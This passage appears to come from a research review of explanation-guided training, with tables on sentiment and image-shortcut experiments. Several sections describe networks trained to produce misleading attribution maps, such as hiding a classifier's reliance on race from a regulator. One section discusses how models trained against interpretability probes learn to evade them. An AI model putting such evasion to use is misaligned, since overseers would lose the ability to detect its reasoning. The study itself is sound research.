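Ferreira and colleagues multiply the attention weights by 100 and apply a softmax before comparing them with the rationale, which may have made the loss easier to evade. For example, if a 25-word sentence has five highlighted words, each with attention of 0.08, and every other word has 0.03, the highlighted words hold 40% of the actual attention but 97% after this step. The model can then nearly satisfy the loss while most of its attention goes to other words. They describe the step only for top-layer attention, so it could account for part of the difference between top-layer attention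 and rollout.

Guiding rollout or input × gradient barely changed even the guided map. The rollout loss ended at 0.064, although models trained on the explanation loss alone reached 0.032. Closing that gap would have lowered the total loss by only 0.032 at $\lambda = 1$. When Ferreira and colleagues raised $\lambda$ as high as 100, the explanation loss approached its minimum, but the cross-entropy rose, more for rollout than for top-layer attention.

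### Constraining the explanation loss

To study models that really do match their targets, Ferreira and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a constraint:

$$\min_\theta\ L_{\text{task}}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_{\text{exp}}(\theta)\le b$$

They solve it by Lagrangian relaxation, which in its usual form is

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lambda\ge 0}\ L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\big(L_{\text{exp}}(\theta) - b\big)$$

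The developer no longer fixes $\lambda$. Instead, $\lambda$ grows while the explanation loss exceeds the bound $b$ and shrinks once the loss falls below $b$.

To choose $b$, they first trained models on the explanation loss alone. They set the validation bound to the average of the lowest validation losses these models reached, and the training bound to about 1.5 times the corresponding average for training data. From each constrained run, they kept the saved version with the lowest cross-entropy among those whose explanation loss was less than 10% above the validation bound. No run with an ordinary weighted sum reached an explanation loss that low.

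The table gives the plausibility of all six maps on held-out SST sentences.

| Guidance | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Input × gradient | ALTI | DecompX with head | DecompX without head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 57.5 |
| Attention, weighted sum | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 58.4 | 57.8 |
| Attention, constrained | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 57.6 | 56.8 |
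| Rollout, weighted sum | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 58.6 | 57.4 |
| Rollout, constrained | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 76.9 | 81.3 |
| Input × gradient, weighted sum | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 58.0 | 57.6 |
| Input × gradient, constrained | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 61.3 | 64.8 |

Constraining top-layer attention raised the score of its own map to near the best achievable but left the DecompX score unchanged. Constraining rollout changed every map. The score for DecompX without the head rose from 57.5 to 81.3, which is good evidence that these models relied more on the highlighted words.

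### The cost in accuracy

The models that relied more on the highlighted words were worse classifiers. The next table gives F1, averaged over the two classes, on SST and on four sets of unseen reviews.

| Guidance | SST test | Movies | Yelp | IMDB | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4 | 91.0 | 94.4 | 91.2 | 83.9 |
| Attention, weighted sum | 94.3 | 93.1 | 95.1 | 91.9 | 84.1 |
| Rollout, weighted sum | 94.1 | 92.7 | 94.8 | 91.9 | 84.2 |
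| Input × gradient, weighted sum | 94.1 | 91.1 | 94.7 | 91.3 | 84.3 |
| Attention, constrained | 94.5 | 90.6 | 94.5 | 90.7 | 83.4 |
| Rollout, constrained | 91.1 | 89.6 | 92.4 | 89.2 | 81.4 |
| Input × gradient, constrained | 91.6 | 75.8 | 89.0 | 83.4 | 80.0 |

With the weighted sum, guidance raised the average on all four unseen datasets, but by at most 2.1 points. Joshi and colleagues found a gain of 6.4 points on Movies, from three runs with the same kind of network, criterion and guided attribution. Much of this smaller gain comes from fewer bad runs, since attention guidance reduced the standard deviation on Movies from 4.4 points to 2.4. Reliance on the highlighted words explains the gain poorly, because these models' other maps hardly changed. Constrained attention guidance matched the rationales better than the weighted sum did, but the gain on unseen reviews disappeared.

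The drop under constrained rollout contradicts the claim that relying on human evidence helps on new data, at least when a developer maximizes that reliance. But the constraint requires more than reliance, because its target, like that of Huang and colleagues' base loss, gives every highlighted word an equal share and other words none. A looser bound might cause a smaller drop. The results for constrained input × gradient are weaker evidence, because only about one seed in three lowered both losses, and Ferreira and colleagues trained extra models until they had 15 that did.

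They also looked for a measurement that would identify the best runs in advance. Neither F1 nor plausibility on held-out SST sentences was clearly related to F1 on unseen reviews, and neither was plausibility on the unseen reviews themselves. To get rationales for that last test, they had a language model draft highlights for 50 Yelp reviews and corrected them by hand. Runs of the same set-up differ little on SST, which makes a relationship hard to detect. But the two set-ups with the lowest SST scores also did worst on every unseen dataset.

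These results all come from one pretrained model and one task. Ferreira and colleagues think other tasks are unlikely to behave differently, because their questions concern the method itself. That is plausible for the evasion, which needs only a lower layer that can mix words, but less convincing for the loss of accuracy, since Kamp and colleagues found that the effect of guidance varied widely with the model and the dataset. SST also has no planted shortcut, so the evidence about what the model relies on comes only from other attribution methods. Deleting the highlighted words and comparing the guided and unguided models' predictions would have been a more direct check.

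### Networks trained to produce misleading maps

Other researchers had already deliberately changed a model's attribution maps a great deal while keeping its predictions nearly the same. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, fine-tuned image networks with cross-entropy plus $\lambda$ times the squared distance between the attribution map and a mask. This is an ordinary explanation loss, except that the mask marked the border of every image, regardless of its content.

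With Grad-CAM and ResNet-50, the altered maps met the criterion for success on 97.3% of 10,000 ImageNet validation images. The network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 74.2%.

One experiment tested whether changing a network's explanation also changed what the network used. It altered a DenseNet-121 so that Grad-CAM no longer highlighted the pixels it had originally ranked highest, then disturbed each image's pixels in different orders. Disturbing them in the order given by the original map had almost the same effect on the altered network as on the original one. Using the new map's order had less effect than using a random order. The altered network apparently still relied on the same evidence as before, and the new map was wrong.

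Heo, Joo and Moon also trained an income classifier that relied on race and sex, then fine-tuned it so that the map gave those two features no weight. Accuracy was essentially unchanged. They present this as something a dishonest developer might do to get a biased model past a regulator. But a developer who really wanted the classifier to ignore race could use exactly the same loss.

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows theoretically that a manipulated model can reproduce arbitrary target maps while its class probabilities stay the same on every data point. For example, if a corner pixel is 0 in every image, adding 100 times its value to the score changes no prediction but raises the input gradient at that pixel by 100. The gradient correctly measures how the score would respond to a change that never occurs in the data.

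*How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion for Grad-CAM and proposes the manipulation as a check that researchers should run on any explanation method. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) keeps the network fixed and alters the image. Changes too small to notice produced arbitrary explanation maps without changing the network's output. The paper attributes this partly to sharp curvature in the network's output function and finds that smoothing the explanation process makes the maps much harder to manipulate.

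These experiments show that a network can satisfy an explanation loss without relying on the region its explanation highlights, but they do not show how often this will happen. The target mask marked the frame of the photograph, which contains almost nothing that helps identify the object, so a network could not rely on that region and stay accurate. If the mask is drawn around the object instead, a network can match it by relying on the object and still be accurate.

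### How much harder global methods are to satisfy

One reply is that developers should guide a global attribution method, since a loss that covers every layer leaves the model fewer ways to match the target without changing what it uses. The constrained rollout results support this, as does Heo, Joo and Moon's attempt to alter SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over many noisy copies of the image. Producing a convincing false map reduced top-five accuracy by about 10%, compared with about 1% for the other methods.

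Covering all the layers is not enough by itself, though. Input × gradient is global in Ferreira and colleagues' sense, yet constraining it raised its own plausibility by 31 points and the plausibility of DecompX with the head by only 3. The corner pixel illustrates one weakness of gradients. Rollout uses only attention weights, so it would not detect that a network gave a highlighted word high attention but a vector close to zero. The large change in DecompX suggests that the constrained rollout models did not do this, but stronger or longer training might produce models that do.

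### Training against interpretability tools

Alignment researchers have argued about a more general form of this problem, in which training would penalise deception or other unwanted reasoning using tools that read a model's internal computations. Such a tool is often a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input. Quintin thinks experiments with saliency losses are relevant here because future tools that can scale to a whole training run will probably also be imperfect.

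The objection to such training predates most of the experiments. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability", because a penalty on detected thoughts favours both better thoughts and thoughts that are harder to detect. In 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique", arguing that developers need those tools to detect when a model is misbehaving. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) describes the risk as a case of Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target.

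Neel Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training*, accepts that this could happen but wants researchers to measure it. He argues that all training applies pressure to some proxy for good behaviour, and he sees no reason in principle to allow proxies based on outputs but forbid those based on internals. He expects gradient descent to find whichever solution is easiest to reach. So the tool has to be very robust if breaking it is the only way to do well on the task, but if a desirable solution is also available, the tool only has to be harder to break than that solution is to learn.

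This fits the experiments on maps. With a mask on the picture frame, there was no desirable solution, and the networks matched the map without changing what they used. The sentiment models could rely on the highlighted words, but doing so lowered F1 on SST by about three points. Rearranging the lower layers did not lower F1, and training with a loss on top-layer attention led to that solution.

Some researchers try to protect the interpretability tool from training. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) acknowledges that a model trained naively against a probe learns to fool it. Goodfire, which develops interpretability methods for training, reports better results when the probe reads a frozen copy of the model and supplies only a reward for reinforcement learning. In the company's work on reducing false statements, the probe still detected them in the trained model.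 Steven Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about language models. He makes an exception for designs, loosely modelled on the brain, in which the reward updates a system's desires but not the beliefs that the tool reads. He later added that such a system could still find by chance a form of deception that the tool misses, and learn to repeat it.

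An explanation loss has neither safeguard, because the optimiser differentiates through the attribution method itself.

Goodfire also suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another. Ferreira and colleagues did this, and testing with DecompX showed what the top-layer attention map did not. But the two sets may not be independent. When Heo, Joo and Moon altered ResNet-50 using layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes relevance scores backwards through the network, gradient maps met the criterion for a false map on 81% of images, even though the loss did not include them. Altering the same network through Grad-CAM did not affect its gradient maps. A developer would therefore have to check whether training with one tool distorts the results of the other.

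Quintin proposes a way to rank attribution methods by how hard they are to fool through training. A researcher marks every feature that could help with a task, then penalises attribution on all of them until the map shows almost none. If the map showed everything the model used, the model could no longer do the task, so any accuracy that remains must come from information the method missed. The most robust method is the one that causes the largest drop in accuracy. By that standard, SmoothGrad, which took a ten-point drop to falsify, is more robust than top-layer attention, where a model can satisfy the loss with almost no drop.

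## Tests on images with planted shortcuts

Researchers who plant a shortcut in images can test directly whether a network uses it by randomising it, removing it or showing it alone. Dembinsky and colleagues did this with three kinds of shortcut. Explanation losses improved the networks' attribution maps far more than their behaviour. Training on masked images improved behaviour more than explanation losses did, but only when the mask could separate the shortcut from the object.

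### Three shortcuts and two networks

The dataset places garments from Fashion-MNIST on photographs from CIFAR-10, with random size, angle and position. The network has to identify which of ten kinds of garment each picture shows. There are three versions with a shortcut:

- **Patch.** A coloured square sits in the upper-left corner, like the markers in some photographs of skin lesions.
- **Background.** The subject of the photograph depends on the garment, so most coats might appear in front of ships.
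- **Colour.** A tint covers the whole picture, much as scanners or hospitals can leave their own overall look on an image.

In the training images, the shortcut matches the garment with a probability $p$ of 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95. Random matching would give $p = 0.1$. A clean version has no shortcut. Each version has 20,000 training images.

Dembinsky and colleagues trained a ResNet18 from scratch and fine-tuned ViT-B/16, a transformer pretrained on ImageNet. They used the four VisFIS objectives, first separately and then together. Two of these, sufficiency and uncertainty, train the network on masked images. The other two, invariance and alignment, are explanation losses, applied here to input gradients. For the uncertainty objective, they covered each garment with a circle, because a garment-shaped hole would have shown what the garment was.

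They trained networks with each objective, using five values of $\lambda$ from 0.05 to 1 and five random seeds per value. They trained the unguided networks with ten seeds.

### Four separate measures

Dembinsky and colleagues measured behaviour in two ways and attribution maps in two ways:

- **Accuracy** is the share of correct answers on 5,000 test images whose shortcut is assigned at random.
- **Reliance** is accuracy on pictures that show only the garment minus accuracy on pictures that show only the shortcut. A network that scores 40% on garments alone and 90% on patches alone has a reliance score of −50 points.
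- **Plausibility** is the share of the attribution that falls inside the garment's outline.
- **Faithfulness** is the Decaying Degradation Score (DDS), which tests whether the pixels that the map ranks highest affect the prediction most.

To compute the DDS, they replaced 5% of the pixels at a time with the average pixel value, once starting from the highest-ranked pixels and once from the lowest. After step $i$, $M_i$ is 1 if the original prediction survives the removal of the highest-ranked pixels and 0 otherwise. $L_i$ is the same for the lowest-ranked pixels. Each of the 20 steps has a weight $w_i$, and the score is

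$$\text{DDS} = \sum_{i=1}^{20} w_i\,(L_i - M_i), \qquad w_i = \left(1 - \frac{i-1}{20}\right)^3$$

The score is high if removing the top-ranked pixels changes the prediction quickly and removing the bottom-ranked ones changes it slowly. Early steps count most, and the eleventh has an eighth of the weight of the first.

They measured plausibility and faithfulness with six attribution methods, including LIME and occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time. They had used only the plain input gradient to guide training.

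### Better behaviour or better maps

Training on masked images raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, compared with at most 1.6 points for the explanation losses. The explanation losses raised the share of attribution inside the garment by up to 14 points on average. The table summarises the results for ResNet18.

| Objective | Accuracy | Reliance on the garment | Plausibility | Faithfulness |
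|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Clearest gains, for patches and strongly linked backgrounds | Clearest increase, in the same settings | Modest gains | Often fell |
| Uncertainty | Rarely improved | Inconsistent | No consistent gain | No clear pattern |
| Invariance and alignment | Small, inconsistent gains | Small, inconsistent gains | Largest gains | Some gains on gradient-based maps |
| All four together | Gains on some patch versions | Large increases for some patches and backgrounds | Large gain on the strongest patch version | Fell on the strongest patch version |

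The benefits of the objectives did not add up when they were combined, unlike in Ying and colleagues' original experiments. But Dembinsky and colleagues reused the $\lambda$ that had worked best for each objective alone, so tuning the $\lambda$ values together might have given better results.

Guidance helped most when the unguided network relied heavily on the shortcut. It brought no notable gain on the clean images. When it improved accuracy on test images with a random shortcut, accuracy often fell, as expected, on test images that kept the training correlation.

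The plausibility gains also varied by attribution method. They carried over from the input gradient to similar methods, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, but were weaker and less consistent with occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which estimate importance by altering parts of the image. A developer who checked a guided network only with gradient-based maps would therefore overestimate the improvement.

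The results for ViT were similar overall, though accuracy had less room to improve because it was already higher without guidance. Faithfulness rose more often for ViT than for ResNet18, but no objective was consistently best.

### Why masks cannot remove a colour cast

The sufficiency objective trains the network on pictures masked to show only the garment. Masking removes all of a patch and most of an informative background. But a tint also covers the garment, so a red-tinted coat is still red-tinted after masking. The network can keep using the tint and still satisfy the objective.

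An explanation loss has the same limit, because an attribution map shows where the evidence lies but not whether the network uses the shape or the colour of those pixels. If the network detects the tint in the coat's pixels, all the attribution can fall inside the coat's outline, and the loss will not penalise it. Invariance and alignment did better relative to sufficiency on tinted pictures, but mainly because sufficiency had lost its advantage.

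Randomly changing the tint during training would address this shortcut more directly. A developer would need to know about the tint but would not need masks.

### Why faithfulness can fall as behaviour improves

With backgrounds at $p = 0.95$, sufficiency improved accuracy and reliance on the garment, but the DDS fell for all six attribution methods. With patches at $p = 0.95$, the combined objective improved accuracy, reliance and plausibility, but the DDS fell again.

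Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the maps had shifted towards the garment more than the network's behaviour had. If a network still uses the patch a little but its map no longer shows this, the map has become less faithful even though the network has improved.

Another possible cause is the DDS formula itself. Suppose an unguided network relies on the patch alone and its map ranks the patch first. Removing the top 5% of pixels changes the prediction at once, so the score is close to its maximum of 5.5. A better network recognises the coat from many pixels, so its prediction might stay the same through the first four steps even if its map ranks every pixel correctly. Those steps have a combined weight of 3.2, so its score would be about 2.3.

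A network trained on masked pictures may be especially hard to disturb by removing pixels. Removing pixels in random order would help test this by showing how easily each network's prediction changes regardless of the map. Filling the removed pixels with random noise instead of the average pixel value led to similar conclusions, so the choice of filler is probably not the main cause.

### Choosing λ with the answer in hand

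For each dataset and objective, Dembinsky and colleagues chose the $\lambda$ with the highest accuracy on the test images with random shortcuts. A developer who has not identified the shortcut would not have such images. They describe this choice in the main text and figure captions, but they write in an appendix that they tuned $\lambda$ on the validation set.

This choice also inflates the gains. Suppose an objective has no effect and accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points. The median of five runs then has a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, and the best of five such medians is on average about 1.2 points too high. Averaging over datasets would not remove this bias, because they chose $\lambda$ separately for each dataset. Selection could therefore explain part of the explanation losses' best average gain of 1.6 points. The same bias applies to masking,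 but it is less likely to explain a gain of 4.8 points.

Choosing $\lambda$ by reliance, plausibility or faithfulness instead can change which objective looks best. Dembinsky and colleagues found that improving one measure did not reliably improve the others, and recommend that researchers state which one they aim to improve.

### X-rays with a link between hospital and disease

An earlier paper, *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019), found a similar gap between maps and behaviour in medical images. It used two chest X-ray tasks built around shortcuts that affect the whole image. In the first task, the network had to detect an enlarged heart in X-rays from two collections. In training, 90% of the healthy patients came from one collection and 90% of the sick patients from the other. In the second, it had to detect pneumonia,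 and the shortcut was whether the X-ray beam had passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. The validation and test sets reversed the link between shortcut and diagnosis in both tasks.

They trained a ResNet-18 with five kinds of guidance:

- **Masked** trains only on images whose pixels outside the mask have been shuffled.
- **ActDiff** penalises differences between the network's internal activations for an image and for its masked copy.
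- **Adversarial** trains the network so that a second network cannot tell from its activations whether the image was masked.
- **GradMask** penalises the gradient, outside the mask, of the gap between the two logits.
- **RRR** is Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty.

The mask for the heart task was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, and the mask for pneumonia was made up of the radiologists' boxes. The table gives average AUC over ten seeds, where 0.5 is chance. The second number in the linked columns is the overlap (IoU) between the input gradient map and the mask.

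| Training | Heart, linked | Heart, no link | Pneumonia, linked | Pneumonia, no link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.70 / 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Masked | 0.77 / 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.56 / 0.07 | 0.50 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 / 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.68 / 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 / 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.62 / 0.10 | 0.65 |
| GradMask | 0.74 / 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.49 / 0.17 | 0.75 |
| RRR | 0.57 / 0.38 | 0.93 | 0.21 / 0.11 | 0.75 |

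Models with better maps often did not predict better. Masked training gave the best AUC on the linked heart task, although its maps overlapped slightly less with the mask than the unguided network's. On pneumonia, GradMask had the best maps and its AUC rose from 0.20 to 0.49, which only took it from ranking patients backwards to ranking them no better than chance.

By contrast, AUC and map overlap rose together across training runs in a synthetic task, where the network counted crosses and a small box in one corner revealed the answer. Viviano and colleagues conclude that the cause of poor generalisation may not always lie in a region that a mask can isolate. That fits the results for colour casts, since a different hospital or view changes the lungs as well as the edges of the picture.

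The penalty weight used for RRR weakens the comparison of methods. The search for settings chose the smallest permitted weight, $\lambda = 0.0001$, on both linked tasks. Either larger weights did not help or the search missed ones that would have, and in both cases the penalty may have been almost inactive.

ActDiff has the opposite problem. When Viviano and colleagues extended the search to much smaller weights, it selected a $\lambda$ of about $10^{-12}$ for linked pneumonia, and the AUC was still 0.71. At that weight, the loss can hardly have affected training, so the improvement over 0.20 probably had another source. For example, passing masked images through the network may have changed the averages that its normalisation layers store.

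Viviano and colleagues also ran tests in which the validation set had the same link as the training set, with $\lambda$ fixed at 1. On the heart task, masked training gave a higher test AUC than the unguided network (0.78 compared with 0.64) but a slightly lower validation AUC (0.93 compared with 0.96), so a developer choosing by validation score would have picked the unguided network. On the pneumonia task, every method scored below chance on the test set.

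They recommend taking validation images from a different setting, such as another hospital. This requires knowing only that the shortcut probably differs between the two settings, not what the shortcut is.

### Shortcuts that resemble useful features

Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, studied a simpler kind of regulariser, which penalises a model's weights instead of its attribution map. They show mathematically how a penalty can favour a shortcut. Their linear model has three kinds of input: features $C$ that experts know to be relevant, features $U$ that are relevant but that nobody has identified as such, and a shortcut $S$. In their synthetic data, the correct output is

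$$Y = 4C_1 - \tfrac12 C_2 + U_1 + 2U_2$$

The penalty applies to the weights on both $U$ and $S$, because the model cannot distinguish them, but not to the weights on $C$. If the shortcut is a mixture of known features, such as $S = 1.5C_1 - 0.5C_2$, the model can use $C_1$ and $C_2$ instead without losing accuracy. The penalty then removes the shortcut.

Now suppose the shortcut is $S = -0.5C_2 + U_1 + 2U_2$. In the training data, $Y$ equals $4C_1 + S$ exactly, so the shortcut can replace both unknown features. After rescaling every input to the same spread, using the shortcut requires one weight of about 2.3, while using the two unknown features requires weights of 1 and 2. An L1 penalty, which sums the sizes of the weights, is about 2.3 for the shortcut and 3 for the features that really matter, so it favours the shortcut. An L2 penalty, which sums the squares of the weights, is lowest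 when the model relies about equally on the shortcut and the unknown features.

The experiments confirmed both patterns. In another test, Hong and colleagues increased the correlation between the shortcut and an unknown feature from about zero to 0.41. The test error with the L2 penalty rose from 0.0001 to 1.48. At the highest correlation, the error without any penalty was 0.24, so the penalty made the model worse.

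One method, causal effect regularisation, worked throughout the synthetic tests. It penalises each input according to an estimate of its true effect on the output. But Hong and colleagues supplied these estimates themselves, and so in effect specified which input was the shortcut.

A mask can supply the same information. If it marks only the patch, the penalty falls only on the shortcut. If it marks the whole background, the penalty also falls on useful context, which corresponds to $U$. For a tint, the mask cannot separate $S$ from $C$, because both occupy the same pixels. This is only an analogy, since attribution penalties on deep networks behave differently from weight penalties on a linear model. Even the weight penalties were less reliable in a neural network, where they failed to remove a shortcut made only of known features.

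### Why Decoy MNIST and Waterbirds gave better results

Explanation losses did much better on some earlier datasets. On Decoy MNIST, the gradient penalty raised accuracy from 55% to about 96%, and on Waterbirds-100, the best guided network gained 7.3 points overall. Several differences in set-up could explain this.

| | Decoy MNIST | Waterbirds-100 | Dembinsky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut matches the label in training | Always | Always | 50%, 80% or 95% of the time |
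| Area penalised | Swatch only | Everything outside the bird's box | Everything outside the garment |
| What the loss measures | Squared raw gradients | Share of attribution inside the box, or difference from it | Share of the gradient outside the garment, or similarity to its outline |
| $\lambda$ | 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.05 to 1 |
| Network | Small, fully connected | Versions of ResNet-50, pretrained | ResNet18 from scratch; pretrained ViT |

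**The strength of the shortcut.** On Decoy MNIST, a method could recover about 41 points of accuracy. Dembinsky and colleagues' averages appear to include versions with weak shortcuts, where even a perfect method could gain little. But weak shortcuts can't fully explain the explanation losses' small gains, because masking gained three times as much in the same study.

Ross and colleagues' mask marked only the swatch, so the network could lower the penalty only by responding less to the swatch or by shrinking its gradients in general. Dembinsky and colleagues penalised the whole background, so plausibility could improve greatly with no change in the use of the shortcut. Suppose a map has 55% of its attribution on the coat, 40% on harmless background and 5% on the patch. If the network stops responding to the harmless background, the coat's share rises to 92%, even though the network responds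 to the patch as much as before. This cannot explain every case, because on the strongest patch version most gradient-based maps did seem to move from the patch to the garment.

**The strength of the loss.** Ross and colleagues' rule is that the two loss terms should be about the same size. In Dembinsky and colleagues' experiments, the invariance loss ranged from about the size of the task loss to a hundredth of it, and $\lambda$ never exceeded 1. They consider this range sufficient because small weights already changed the maps and larger ones added little. However, a much larger weight might still affect accuracy, even if it barely changed the maps further.

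A fully connected network has separate weights for each pixel, so it can learn to ignore the corners without changing how it processes the digit, whereas a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere. This difference probably matters less than it seems, because Friedrich and colleagues' small convolutional network also recovered well on Decoy FashionMNIST when the penalty covered only the decoy.

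Dembinsky and colleagues guided only input gradients, but the choice of layer made a large difference on Waterbirds-100. When Rao and colleagues used the Energy loss to guide an ordinary ResNet-50 on that dataset, overall accuracy rose by 0.4 points with guidance at the input and by 7.3 points with guidance at the last convolutional layer. The input-level test is the Waterbirds test closest to Dembinsky and colleagues' set-up, and its result agrees with theirs.

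The way researchers chose $\lambda$ does not explain the disagreement. Rao and colleagues used a fixed $\lambda$ for Waterbirds-100 and kept the unseen combinations of bird and background out of the validation set. Dembinsky and colleagues chose $\lambda$ on the test itself, which gave them an advantage, yet their explanation losses gained less.

Ghitu and colleagues also had masks of the irrelevant areas, and report that their stricter gradient penalty cut test errors by 20% compared with earlier methods. This fits the view that explanation losses work better when the mask isolates the shortcut. A direct test would repeat Dembinsky and colleagues' patch experiment with a mask over the patch alone, larger values of $\lambda$ and guidance at the last convolutional layer, changing only one of these at a time.
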